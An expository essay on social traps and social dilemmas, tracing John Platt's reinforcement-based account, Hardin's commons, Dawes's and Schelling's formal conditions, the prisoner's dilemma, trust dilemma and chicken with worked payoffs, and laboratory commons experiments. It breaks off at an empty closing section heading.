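# Social traps, collective-bad dilemmas and arms races

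## What a social trap is

A social trap is a situation in which immediate or personal rewards draw people into a course of action that harms them or their group and is hard to leave. The standard example is a pasture that anyone may graze. Each owner earns more by adding another cow, so the herds grow until no grass is left and all the owners are poorer than when they began. None of them wanted this, but none could have prevented it alone by keeping a cow at home, because the neighbours' cows would have eaten the grass anyway. Writers have also applied the term to smoking, pesticide use, the decline of railways, inflation and the building of nuclear weapons.

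The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the pasture example famous, crediting it to a pamphlet William Forster Lloyd published in 1833. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture land open to all, where war, poaching and disease had for centuries kept the numbers of people and animals well below what the land could carry. In his account, trouble starts when society becomes stable and those checks fall away. Each herdsman then asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from its sale but share the damage from overgrazing with everyone else who uses the land, so he adds it.

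The American physicist John Platt (1918–1992) named the wider class five years later in *Social Traps*, a 1973 article in *American Psychologist*. He compared such situations to a fish trap. People, organisations or whole societies set off in a direction that later proves unpleasant or lethal, and they see no easy way to back out.

### The Michigan group

Platt had spent much of his career in molecular biophysics at the University of Chicago, and scientists knew him best for "Strong Inference" (1964), an essay on method. In 1965 he moved to the University of Michigan, where he became associate director of its Mental Health Research Institute. He worked on traps there with John Cross, an economist interested in bargaining; Mel Guyer, a game theorist who studied how players settle into conflict or cooperation; and Gardner Quarton, a psychiatrist who wanted to know what rewards could explain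 and cure. Platt's interest was general systems theory. He presented their joint work in progress to the American Psychological Association in Honolulu in September 1972, and the article is the text of that address.

The four began by asking how the findings of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained behaviour by its consequences, applied to self-control and to dealings between people. Then they read Hardin, and after him the economist Thomas Schelling, whose article "The Ecology of Micromotives" (1971) catalogued several dozen situations in which people pursuing their own modest aims produce a result that almost nobody wants. In one, red and green people are placed at random on a chessboard and move from time to time. Each has only a mild preference for neighbours of the same colour, yet the board soon separates into red and green districts. Platt recalled that the group "suddenly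 saw" that many of these cases could be described in Skinner's terms.

The idea's appeal was partly moral. Platt thought that many of the most troublesome social problems are difficult because of a trap, not because of "stupidity or avarice or immorality". He contrasted this with the view of a long line of writers, from St Paul to Arthur Koestler, who had blamed human trouble on a flaw inside the person. If he was right, well-meaning people could also produce the bad result, and urging them to behave better would do little about it.

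### Reinforcement and its reversal

Reinforcement, in Skinner's psychology, is the process by which the consequence of an act changes how often the act recurs. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often. Platt wrote the sequence with three letters: S for the situation an organism is in, B for the behaviour it emits there, and R for the result that its surroundings return. The result alters the situation, the organism acts again, and so the sequence repeats. A plus sign marks a result that makes B more probable the next time S comes round, and a minus sign marks a result that makes B less probable. (Psychologists usually call a result with a minus sign punishment. They keep "negative reinforcement" for something else, the strengthening of an act by the removal of something unpleasant.)

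A trap needs an act with two results of opposite sign. Platt therefore added a letter to each R, writing RS for the short-run result and RL for the long-run result:

- Trap: S, then B, then RS+ and later RL−. The act pays at once and does harm in the end, so people keep doing it.
- Fence: S, then B, then RS− and later RL+. The act hurts at once and would pay in the end, so people avoid it.

He also called the fence a countertrap, and he called the change of sign between the two results a reversal of reinforcers. A parallel pair, the group trap and the group fence, classifies results by who receives them instead of when they arrive. A group trap combines a positive personal result (RP+) with a negative result for the group (RG−), as on the pasture, and a group fence combines a negative personal result (RP−) with a positive result for the group (RG+).

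To explain why immediate results outweigh delayed ones, Platt drew on Skinner, who held that consequences within a second or a few seconds shape behaviour more than those that arrive after five minutes or an hour, let alone at the end of term, when a student gets his grades. An organism can link an immediate result to the act that produced it, but a late result could have come from any of thousands of earlier acts. Platt also cited Alexander Hamilton, who in the *Federalist Papers* treated the pull of immediate personal advantage over long-run public interest as a central problem in designing a government.

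This explanation fits smoking better than it fits the pasture. A herdsman may see the grass thinning today and know exactly which cows are responsible, but he is unmoved because most of the loss falls on other people. The two pairs of symbols look alike, but delay weakens the link between an act and its cost, while the group case leaves the link clear and shifts most of the cost to others. A remedy that brings consequences forward in time, such as an early warning, may not help with a group problem.

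The signs also leave out an essential feature of a fish trap, the difficulty of getting out. They show the consequences of an act but not how hard it would be to stop. A man who eats too much at one dinner gets RS+ and some small RL−, but he can eat less tomorrow. Platt's verbal description does include the lack of an easy way back. Without that condition, the term "social trap" would cover every temptation.

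### Three classes of trap

The Michigan group had worked through some 40 cases and subcases by the time Platt wrote. He sorted them into three broad classes, each containing both traps and fences.

Most one-person traps come from delay. Smoking gives a chemical reward, and perhaps a social one, years before it causes lung cancer. Saving for old age is the corresponding fence, because the saver goes without now and benefits later. Other one-person traps come from ignorance. A fish swims into a trap without knowing that it cannot swim out again, and a man who shoots a friend says he "didn't know it was loaded". Platt also described sliding reinforcers, rewards that shrink a little each time a person repeats the act until they turn into punishments. His example was drug addiction, which begins with a thrill shared among friends and ends as a necessity that the addict regrets for most of his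 waking hours. People continue for a long time because they hope the old reward will return.

In a missing-hero trap, one person could solve the problem for everybody, but the personal burden or risk deters each of them. By the definitions above, it is a group fence. Schelling gave the classic example. On a summer Sunday evening, thousands of cars are returning from Cape Cod on a two-lane road when a mattress falls off a station wagon into the northbound lane. Each driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers round it, and the queue grows to several miles. Drivers far back do not know what the trouble is. Those at the front have waited so long that they will not take more time, and perhaps risk their lives, to drag it away. Those who have got past have no further reason to care. Platt acknowledged that training makes a difference. He described an outing in the Utah mountains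 with mostly Mormon students, who formed a caravan of 14 cars almost automatically and got out to push whenever one stuck in the snow. But he thought that even people of great goodwill respond to how hard or dangerous the job is, and he gave the reluctance to testify against the Mafia as an example.

Platt's other example of a missing hero has held up less well. Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 people had watched three attacks over more than half an hour and that nobody had called the police during that time. Platt repeated the story with "more than 30 neighbors" at their windows, and reasoned that each had been weighing the nuisance of testifying in court and the chance that the killer would come after them.

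*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compares the story with the trial transcripts and other legal documents, drawing on the work of Joseph De May, a local lawyer and historian. The prosecution called five witnesses from the flats overlooking the street. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted at Moseley and scared him off, after which Genovese got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight. The later, fatal attack happened in a stairwell that only one known witness could have seen. Several residents have since claimed that they or their relatives rang the police after the first attack, but Manning and colleagues consider these recollections, many of them decades old, too weak to settle the matter. But an assistant district attorney on the case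 believed that many people, possibly more than 38, had heard the screams, and he kept two witnesses out of the trial because their conduct had been so bad.

The correction matters for Platt because a fence requires people who understand what is needed but hold back because of the personal consequences. One trial witness saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Ignorance explains her conduct at least as well as fear does. Platt's account may still be partly right, since New York had no emergency number in 1964 and officers at the local station reportedly treated callers harshly. Manning and colleagues also distinguish the story from the laboratory research it prompted. Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are more likely to help when alone than when others are present is among the most replicated in social psychology, and it does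 not depend on what happened in Queens.

The pasture belongs to Platt's third class, individual goods that add up to collective bads. If only one or two owners withdraw their cows, the outcome does not change, although Platt remarked that people of goodwill often recommend doing this. No single owner has done anything wrong. If few enough owners used the land, their private gains would add up to a gain for the village, and the harm appears only when too many people do the same thing. The resulting problem can be called a collective-bad dilemma, a term close to Platt's wording, in which each actor gains by an act whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when all do it. Most researchers call it a social dilemma, a term that the psychologist Robyn Dawes introduced a few years after Platt's article. Platt put the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in this class, along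 with a party game in which two bidders end up paying more than a dollar for a dollar. He did not regard such problems as hopeless. He wrote that Hardin had made his cattle owners out to be stupider than they were, since real communities have long rationed scarce goods with licences, bag limits and tickets.

### Other lists, and what falls outside them

Cross and Guyer went on to write a book, also called *Social Traps* (1980), in which they sorted traps by cause. Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, summarised their list in a review:

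- time-delay traps, in which people misjudge costs and benefits because the two are separated in time;
- ignorance traps, in which people simply do not know the real costs and benefits;
- sliding-reinforcer traps, in which costs and benefits change gradually and people fail to notice;
- externality traps, in which the actions of others change the costs and benefits that a person faces;
- collective traps, in which costs and benefits to the individual differ from those to the group;
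- hybrid traps, which combine several of these causes.

The list splits Platt's third class into externality traps and collective traps. Platt had kept the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game described below, together with the tragedy of the commons, but Costanza gives the first as the example of an externality trap and the second as the example of a collective trap. The missing hero is no longer a separate class. Cross and Guyer also described what all traps have in common. They wrote that people use reinforcements "like road signs", heading towards rewards and away from punishments. This usually gets people where they want to go, but occasionally the signs lead somewhere unfortunate.

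Costanza concluded from this that people enter traps because they misperceive costs and benefits. This explains delay, ignorance and sliding rewards reasonably well, but not the pasture, where each herdsman can calculate correctly and the grass still disappears. Costanza's own observation that people get caught in the dollar game even with full information about its rules and prize is also evidence against his explanation. He is more convincing when he describes people in these traps as having limited rationality, enough to get in but not enough to see the trap and stay out. But foresight helps only a person who can stay out. If a herdsman foresees the overgrazing and keeps his cow at home, he has a smaller herd and the other herds soon strip the pasture anyway.

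Platt did not count traffic accidents as traps, nor many fights and conflicts of interest, nor business failures in which the owner expected a risk from the beginning. He gave no rule for these exclusions, but his notation implies one for conflicts of interest. When one side's gain is simply the other's loss, there is no outcome that both would prefer, and so no collective harm to set against the private reward. Business failures are harder to exclude. Someone opening a restaurant knows that most of the risk lies ahead, but so does a smoker who has read the warning on the packet, and Platt counted smoking as a trap. Perhaps the difference is that the restaurant owner accepts a gamble once, with the possible loss in view, while each cigarette brings a small reward and adds a harm too slight to notice, though cases near this line will remain arguable.

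### The charge of circularity

Critics of Skinner had long complained that his definition of reinforcement is circular. If a reinforcer is whatever makes a behaviour more frequent, then the statement that reinforcement makes behaviour more frequent is true by definition and explains nothing. The same complaint applies to social traps. An analyst sees that a harmful habit persists, infers that it must bring some short-run reward, and then uses that reward to explain why the habit persists.

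Platt raised the objection himself and gave two replies. His first was that the Darwinian phrase "the survival of the fittest" is circular in the same way as reinforcement but still useful. He added that Skinner seemed to think of habits as surviving in a person much as species survive in an ecosystem. His second reply was that reinforcers are better defined than fitness, because food, water, sex, petting, praise and random jackpots have similar and predictable effects on a wide range of organisms.

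The comparison with Darwin does not help him much, because a fault in one theory does not excuse the same fault in another. The reply about food and praise is better, and psychologists already had a version of it. In a 1950 paper on the problem, the psychologist Paul Meehl quoted an earlier passage that calls it a "partial escape from circularity". On this view, as Meehl discussed it, a stimulus such as food that has proved reinforcing in one situation will also reinforce in others and with other animals. An experimenter who has tested food on one task can therefore predict what it will do on the next, and the claim is empirical because that prediction could turn out wrong.

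*The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university text on learning, groups together several theories on which an event that reinforces in one situation fails to do so in another, contrary to what Skinner had claimed. In *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991) reviewed attempts to predict what will reinforce, and traced improvements on Meehl's approach through two later ones. David Premack proposed comparing how often an individual does two things when free to do either. The chance to do the more frequent one should then reinforce the less frequent one. Timberlake and others modified this, proposing that access to even a rare activity can serve as a reward if circumstances hold that activity below the level at which the individual would freely engage in it.

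Such methods avoid circular reasoning about a rat or a pupil, whose free choices an observer can record beforehand, but they are much harder to apply to a cabinet or a board of directors. A claim that an arms programme continued because it rewarded the people in charge therefore needs evidence of the reward, such as budgets, votes or promotions, that is independent of the programme's continuation. The case is stronger if the behaviour also changed when the reward did. Platt's essay relies mostly on anecdotes and rarely meets this standard. It offers a way of describing traps and a guess at their mechanism that needs testing case by case.

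### The same conflicts as games

Game theory, which was Guyer's field, describes many of the same situations without assuming anything about how people learn. Its players look ahead and compare outcomes. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own choice.

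An equilibrium in this sense is not necessarily good. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Schelling observed that the body of a hanged man is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, and "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right". An overgrazed pasture can also be in equilibrium.

The best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which defecting gives each player a better outcome whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the usual story, as Platt tells it, the police hold two men for a misdemeanour, suspect them of a more serious crime, and question them separately. If both keep silent, they get off lightly. If both talk, both get the standard sentence for the more serious crime. If only one talks, he goes free with a reward, and the other gets a doubly severe sentence. Keeping silent counts as cooperating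 with the other prisoner, and talking counts as defecting.

Suppose each man gets a payoff of 3 if both keep silent and 1 if both talk, while a lone talker gets 5 and his silent partner gets 0. Talking gives a man 5 rather than 3 if his partner keeps silent, and 1 rather than 0 if his partner talks, so it is a dominant strategy for each man. Both therefore talk and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept silent. This is the only equilibrium, because in any other combination at least one man would gain by switching to talking.

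Changing one of these payoffs produces a different game. Suppose that a man who talks while his partner stays silent later suffers for it, perhaps because the partner's friends take revenge, and that this lowers his payoff for betrayal from 5 to 2. Silence is now the best response to silence, while talking is still the best response to talking. This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not. In the hunting story, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they cooperate, but neither is confident that the other will.

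If betrayal is still worth 5 but joint defection is worth −1 to each player instead of 1, the game becomes *chicken*, named after two drivers who race straight at each other to see who swerves first. Swerving is cooperating. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but if the other will not, he does better to swerve himself, because a crash is the worst outcome for both. There are again two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives on, so the players disagree about which is better.

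The table ranks the four outcomes as one of the players sees them, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 4 |

(In the hunting story the ranks 2 and 3 tie, because a hare is worth the same to a hunter whatever his partner does.)

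The games differ most in what a player should do when he becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, the payoffs above can be used to compare the two choices. In the trust dilemma, cooperating brings 3*p* on average and defecting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Cooperation is better once *p* exceeds one half, so reassurance works. In chicken, cooperating again brings 3*p*, but defecting brings 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. Cooperation is better only while *p* is below one third. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does better to keep going, so reassurance makes things worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings 4*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from cooperating, so a player's opinion of his partner doesn't affect his choice.

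Platt's plus and minus signs do not separate these cases. On the pasture, defecting brings a private reward whatever the neighbours do. In Platt's account of the railways, people switch to cars as the service declines, which makes it decline further, until everybody is stuck in traffic and wishes, too late, for the train. A traveller who would gladly have taken the train if enough others did was in something closer to a trust dilemma, with no temptation to exploit anybody. Both stories end in a collective loss that no single person can undo, so an observer cannot tell them apart by the ending alone. The observer also needs to know how the people involved rank the outcomes, and needs evidence for this other than the choices being explained, because payoffs inferred from behaviour are as circular as reinforcers are.

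## How individual gains add up to a collective loss

Suppose that *n* herders share a pasture and each may add one cow. A cow earns its owner 10, and the grass it eats costs every herder 2, including the owner. A herder who adds a cow is therefore 8 better off than if he hadn't, whatever his neighbours do. But if everyone adds a cow, each herder earns 10 and loses 2 for every cow, which leaves him with 10 − 2*n*. This is a loss when there are more than five herders, and with ten herders each loses 10.

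The table shows what one herder in a group of ten ends up with.

| Neighbours who add a cow | He keeps his at home | He adds his |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 |
| 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 9 | −18 | −10 |

Adding beats keeping by 8 in every row, while both columns fall as more neighbours add.

The outcome depends on the number of herders, *n*. Each added cow earns its owner 10 but does 2*n* damage in total, so if every herder adds one, they all lose when *n* is greater than 5. With three herders, each gains 4, and with five they break even. This fits Platt's claim that the harm comes from excessive numbers.

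"Excessive numbers", however, can mean too many herders or too many cows. In the example, whether an extra cow makes the group poorer depends on how many people share the grass. With ten herders, even the first extra cow does, because its owner gains 8 while the nine others lose 18 between them. On a real pasture, the first few extra cows may harm nobody because the grass grows back, and the damage starts only when the herd eats the grass faster than it regrows. A village with that kind of pasture should allow extra cows up to that point, whereas the ten herders should allow none.

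### The conditions for a dilemma

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined the many-player case by two inequalities. Let *D*(*m*) be the payoff to each defector when *m* players cooperate, and *C*(*m*) the payoff to each cooperator when *m* players, himself included, cooperate. A group of *n* players faces a social dilemma if:

1. *D*(*m*) > *C*(*m* + 1) for every *m* from 0 to *n* − 1, so that a player always does better by defecting than by becoming one more cooperator;
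2. *D*(0) < *C*(*n*), so that everyone does worse when all defect than when all cooperate.

In the pasture example, *D*(*m*) is 10 − 2(*n* − *m*) and *C*(*m*) is −2(*n* − *m*). The two sides of the first inequality always differ by 8. The second inequality becomes 10 − 2*n* < 0, which holds when *n* is greater than 5.

Both inequalities compare a person's payoff only with other payoffs the same person might get. Dawes preferred this to adding up everybody's gains and losses, because some of these are hard to compare. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, residents were asked to walk or cycle, but each did better to drive, since one car adds almost nothing to the smog. Nobody can measure a driver's convenience against the exhaust a cyclist breathes, but each resident can say whether he would prefer a town in which everybody drives or one in which nobody does.

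Dawes also corrected Hardin's arithmetic. Hardin put the gain from an extra animal at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the damage at a fraction of −1. If the total damage is only 1, the herdsmen as a group roughly break even. A true dilemma requires the total damage to exceed the gain. In Dawes's example, a pasture supports ten bulls at 1,000 pounds each, but with an eleventh, each bull reaches only 900 pounds. The herdsman who adds a second bull now owns 1,800 pounds instead of 1,000, while the total on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

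The same condition explains why Hardin and Adam Smith could both be right about self-interest. Smith's baker feeds his customers by working for his own profit. Economists call an effect of one person's behaviour on others who have not agreed to it an *externality*. These effects are helpful in Smith's market, but on Hardin's pasture they are harmful and outweigh the private gain.

### When only some people hold back

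Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied cases where some people hold back and others don't. He asked how small a group could be and still have its members gain by holding back together, even if everybody else carried on. He called this number *k*. On the pasture, each herder who keeps the extra cow at home gives up 10 and saves every herder 2. Five herders who hold back together only break even, so *k* is 6. If six of the ten herders agree to hold back, each ends with −8 instead of −10. The other four keep their extra cows and end with 2 each.

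The six have good reason to resent the four, but they are still better off than with no agreement. Any one of them would do better still by leaving, ending with 0 instead of −8, but the five who remained would be back at −10. An agreement that benefits every member can therefore collapse unless something binds them to it.

The four outsiders have no reason to join, even as a group. As long as the six hold back, the four get 2 each if they add their cows and 0 each if they keep them at home. Schelling pointed out that a coalition can be too large, leaving outsiders who no longer face a dilemma among themselves. With twelve herders, the six outsiders would each end with −2 and could gain from an agreement of their own.

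In this example, *k* stays at six however many herders there are. Schelling compared this kind of case with shipowners who want a lighthouse. They need enough contributors to make each share affordable, and it does not matter how many other ships use the light for free. In whaling, the outcome depends on how many crews stay outside the agreement. If enough of them hunt without limit, the restrained crews will not benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are.

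It is also not always best for everyone to cooperate. When Schelling wrote, the United States had not had a confirmed case of smallpox since 1949, but complications from the vaccine killed six to eight Americans a year. He imagined the health service announcing that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated, and that once that many were, anyone would be better off without the vaccine. "What do you elect for your children?" he asked. People in that position have to agree on who will be exempt as well as how many will be vaccinated.

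Dawes noted that in a repeated two-person game, each player sees what the other did and can respond on the next move, so each can try to influence how the other plays. A large group also lacks this defence. A herder may not know which neighbour added a cow, and if he does know and adds one of his own in revenge, he also hurts the eight herders who added none.

### How traps and dilemmas overlap

Dawes thought that most social dilemmas are also social traps, but he noted two exceptions. Some dilemmas involve no delay. In others, even defecting brings a loss, because so many other people are bound to defect. In the bottom row of the pasture table, for example, a herder whose nine neighbours have all added cows ends with −10 if he joins them and −18 if he doesn't. The −10 is better, but it is hardly the personal reward in Platt's notation. A follower of Skinner could reply that escaping something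 worse also strengthens behaviour, but there is no longer any gain to attract the herder.

Many traps involve only one person. *The Commons Dilemma* (Hine, 1990), a master's thesis reviewing more than 20 years of research, sorted traps into four types by whether they catch individuals or groups and whether the harm is immediate or delayed.

| | The harm comes at once | The harm comes later |
|---|---|---|
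| **It falls on the actor** | Touching a hot stove | Smoking |
| **It falls mostly on others** | A prisoner's dilemma played once | Overfishing |

Touching a hot stove is not a trap, because the pain stops people from doing it again. Smoking is a trap without a group dilemma, since a smoker alone on an island would damage his lungs just as badly. A prisoner's dilemma played once is a dilemma without lock-in, because neither prisoner has a continuing course of action to abandon. Overfishing combines both problems, because one boat's catch reduces what the other boats can take and much of the loss comes in later seasons.

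The table leaves out how hard it is to stop, which also matters in a social trap. A fisherman with no debts and another trade could leave an overfished sea tomorrow, but one who owes money on his boat could not.

Some definitions combine the two distinctions. Weber and Messick describe a social dilemma as a conflict between the short-term interests of individuals and the longer-term interests of their groups. That describes overfishing well, but it contrasts both individuals with groups and the short term with the long term. A crew with sole rights to a lake can neglect the future but has no other crews to neglect. When several crews share a fishery and it collapses, the definition doesn't help determine whether they neglected the future or each other.

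### Short sight and full knowledge

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 1 today and will do him harm worth 3 in thirty years, but he gives the harm only a quarter of its proper weight. He calculates a net benefit of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so he lights it. If a doctor persuades him to count the harm in full, the result becomes 1 − 3 = −2, and he has a reason to stop, though nicotine may make stopping hard. Education helps here because his mistake was about his own interests.

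The herder has made no such mistake, which shows that people can be caught in a trap even when they foresee all its consequences. His calculation of 10 − 2 already includes his full share of the damage. Even if he learned exactly when the grass would fail, adding a cow would still leave him 8 better off, and he might hurry to add it.

Teaching could change his decision by making him care more about his neighbours' losses, rather than by helping him see further ahead. His cow costs the nine neighbours 18 in total, so he will keep it at home if he gives their losses more than 8/18, or four-ninths, of the weight he gives his own. Dawes allowed for such concern by separating payoffs, such as money or safety, from *utilities*, which cover everything a person values in a choice, including altruism, social norms and conscience. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain of getting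 away with it. Similarly, a group's payoffs in money may form a dilemma when its members' utilities do not.

Platt thought education was necessary for anticipating problems but not sufficient, because highly educated societies are still caught in many traps. He wanted people to use education to design better rewards. *Social traps and environmental policy* similarly concludes that a broad ecological perspective can get people out of some traps, but only when combined with effective public policy.

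### Experiments with a shared pool

Psychologists have tried to separate the two causes in the laboratory. In the usual design, as Hine describes it, a group shares a pool of points that its members can later exchange for money or prizes. In each round every player takes some points, and then the pool grows back at a set rate, generally up to a limit. The experimenter asks the players to collect as much as they can and to make the pool last. Most games run for about ten rounds or until the pool is empty.

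Suppose that players share a pool of 100 points and that whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a maximum of 100. A person playing alone can take 50 every round indefinitely. Four people can each take 12.5 a round, which gives each of them 125 over ten rounds. If one of them empties the pool in the first round while the others take their 12.5, he gets 62.5 and the game ends.

Grabbing everything at the start is thus a poor choice for a player with three patient partners. It makes sense if the player expects them to grab first. It also makes sense in a round the player knows is the last, so experimenters usually conceal the number of rounds. The pool differs in this way from the ten herders' pasture, where defecting benefits each herder whatever the others do. A collapse alone does not show whether the players were impatient, greedy or distrustful.

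Edney and Harper (1978), in *The Effects of Information in a Resource Management Problem*, tested whether informing players would keep them from exhausting a shared pool. Most groups harvested for quick gain and destroyed the pool early, even after the experimenters explained that doing so would defeat itself. Most groups that were given the best harvesting strategy did the same. Ignorance of what to do cannot explain those groups' failures, but a player who knows the best strategy may still doubt that the others will follow it.

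Groups whose members could talk generally managed the pool better, and their members took more from it. Dawes reports the same pattern from Brechner's 1977 pool experiment. But talking lets players both explain the task to one another and promise restraint, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from better understanding and how much from trust.

Messick and McClelland separated the effect of delay from the effect of sharing more directly in a 1983 experiment, described in Sattler's *Solving Social Dilemmas* (1988). They asked 56 psychology students to take as many points as possible from a regenerating pool without exhausting it. Some students managed a pool alone, while others shared one in groups of three or six. Every student had to weigh points now against points later, but those in groups also faced a conflict with one another, because anyone could take what the others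 left. The students working alone kept their pools going longer.

This is good evidence that sharing adds a difficulty of its own, but self-interest may not explain the whole difference. A student alone can take a few points and see how that affects the pool. In a group of six, the pool also depends on five other people's decisions, so its growth is harder to understand. Dawes made a similar observation about a different pool experiment. It seemed to him that the one-person condition mainly tested whether an individual could work out the best solution.

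Later work supports the effect of group size. Hine combined ten studies and found an average correlation of −0.31 between group size and cooperation or good management, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The strength of the correlation averaged 0.42 in studies that counted how many rounds the pool lasted, but only 0.07 in those that looked at the harvest in each round.

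Cooperation may fall in larger groups partly because their members have more to gain by defecting. Dawes singled out an experiment by Bonacich and colleagues (1976) that kept the relevant payoff differences equal in groups of three, six and nine. Bonacich and colleagues had expected cooperation to stay the same, but it still fell as the groups grew. Perhaps players in a larger group think it more likely that somebody will defect.

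Researchers can also isolate the incentive by removing it and leaving everything else in place. In three experiments by Edney and Bell, groups had to divide their total harvest equally, so nobody could gain at the others' expense by taking more. On the ten herders' pasture, the same rule would turn the owner's gain of 10 from an extra cow into a gain of 1 for each herder, against a loss of 2, so no herder would want to add one. Hine calculated an average correlation of 0.23 between equal division and better management. Players still had to think ahead, so the improvement suggests that rivalry had been part of the problem. But there were only three studies, and in one of them equal division helped only when players were free to choose how much to harvest.

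### When information helps anyway

In other experiments, information changed how people acted in a dilemma, but it did not always make them more cooperative. Sattler describes a 1976 study by Stern in which 48 undergraduates, in groups of four, chose between driving alone and joining a car pool while their petrol supply ran down. A detailed explanation of the long-term consequences led more of them to share cars, but short messages did not. In Mack and Knight's 1972 study of the prisoner's dilemma, players who received a clearer explanation of the payoffs became more competitive.

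These findings need not conflict, because they involve different kinds of ignorance. Stern's students learned about a future shortage, while a player who finally understands a prisoner's dilemma learns that defecting always gives him a higher payoff. Learning about delayed harm can correct short-sightedness, but learning about the incentives may show someone an opportunity he had missed.

Appeals to morality have also worked better than Platt's argument would suggest. Dawes and his colleagues read players a 938-word sermon on group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics. In both Santa Barbara and Eugene, players who heard it but could not talk to each other cooperated about as often as members of earlier groups that had discussed their choice. Dawes admitted that the sermon mixed logic, emotion, social pressure and hints of what the experimenter wanted. He also called the whole body of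 experiments "lousy simulations" of dilemmas involving thousands or millions of people. The experiments do not show that a sermon would prevent overfishing, but they do show that behaviour in a dilemma can change while the payoffs stay the same.

### Telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Schelling began his paper with the magazine coverage that followed. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everybody would wear them and nobody would mind.

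His remark fits two different games, both of which can leave players bareheaded. Many players believed that a helmet made them less effective. If that was their reason, a man would gain an edge by taking his off even when everybody else wore one, and the players were in a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared ridicule or were vain. A player who went bareheaded only because a helmet made him look timid would have no reason to remove it once all the others wore theirs, so for him the game was a trust dilemma.

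Schelling distinguished better outcomes that hold by themselves once people reach them, or confidently expect to, from those that need an enforceable contract, coercion or some similar device. The ten herders need enforcement. Their restraint would hold by itself if a man who added a cow also lost some of his good name, losing 2 for every neighbour who had kept his own cow at home. If all nine neighbours hold back, adding now brings him 8 − 18, or −10, so he holds back as well. If none of them does, nobody disapproves and he gains 8 by adding. He keeps his cow at home as long as at least five of the nine do. Everyone holding back is therefore now an equilibrium, as is everyone adding a cow and being ruined.

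The most useful question is what an actor would do if he were sure that everyone else was cooperating. Psychologists distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit cooperative partners, and fear is the wish to avoid being the only one who cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by betraying a silent partner (5 instead of 3) and 1 by betraying a partner who betrays him (1 instead of 0), so he has both motives to defect. In the trust dilemma he loses 1 by betraying a silent partner, so his only motive to defect is fear.

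Asking the other players whether they will cooperate is unlikely to settle the matter, because anyone who intends to exploit the others has every reason to promise cooperation. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee saw this in an experiment with groups of eight who played once for real money. Each player received $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, but whatever the others did, a player made $8 more by defecting than by cooperating. In one condition, the players had to state publicly what they would do, and all of them promised to cooperate, but 71 per cent did.

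How people behave is better evidence, especially when the others are already cooperating. If people secretly break an agreement that everyone else is keeping, that suggests a prisoner's dilemma. If they keep complying after inspections stop, a trust dilemma is more likely. An observer can also compare groups that differ in how much their members expect one another to cooperate, since this confidence should raise cooperation in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

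On this test, many people treat a prisoner's dilemma in money as a trust dilemma. Dawes found three studies that had asked players what they expected of others, and in all three those who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves. People who have already decided to cooperate might also expect more cooperation because they assume that others are like them. But the $8 experiment also points to a trust dilemma. Cooperation was 30 per cent among players who could not talk, 32 per cent among those who discussed an unrelated topic for ten minutes, and 72 per cent among those who could discuss the choice itself. Talking had not changed the $8, so it must have changed what the players expected or how they felt about taking the money. Some felt so strongly that they asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them.

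The remedy depends on which game people are in. In a trust dilemma, they need credible assurance that the others will cooperate. A compulsory rule can provide this by moving everyone at once, and it may need little policing afterwards because nobody wants to go back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the others will cooperate still gains by exploiting them, so cooperation needs a penalty or contract that lasts as long as the temptation. An organiser who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a trust dilemma will collect pledges that people have reason to break. The opposite mistake wastes money on policing people who would have complied anyway.

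Real groups probably contain both kinds of people. Suppose six of the ten herders don't care about their reputation and the other four do. Each of those four would see at most three neighbours holding back, which is too few, so all ten add their cows. If the village can restrain two of the six, each of the four sees five neighbours holding back and keeps his own cow at home without being threatened, so six cows stay off the grass in total.

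## Why leaving a trap gets more expensive

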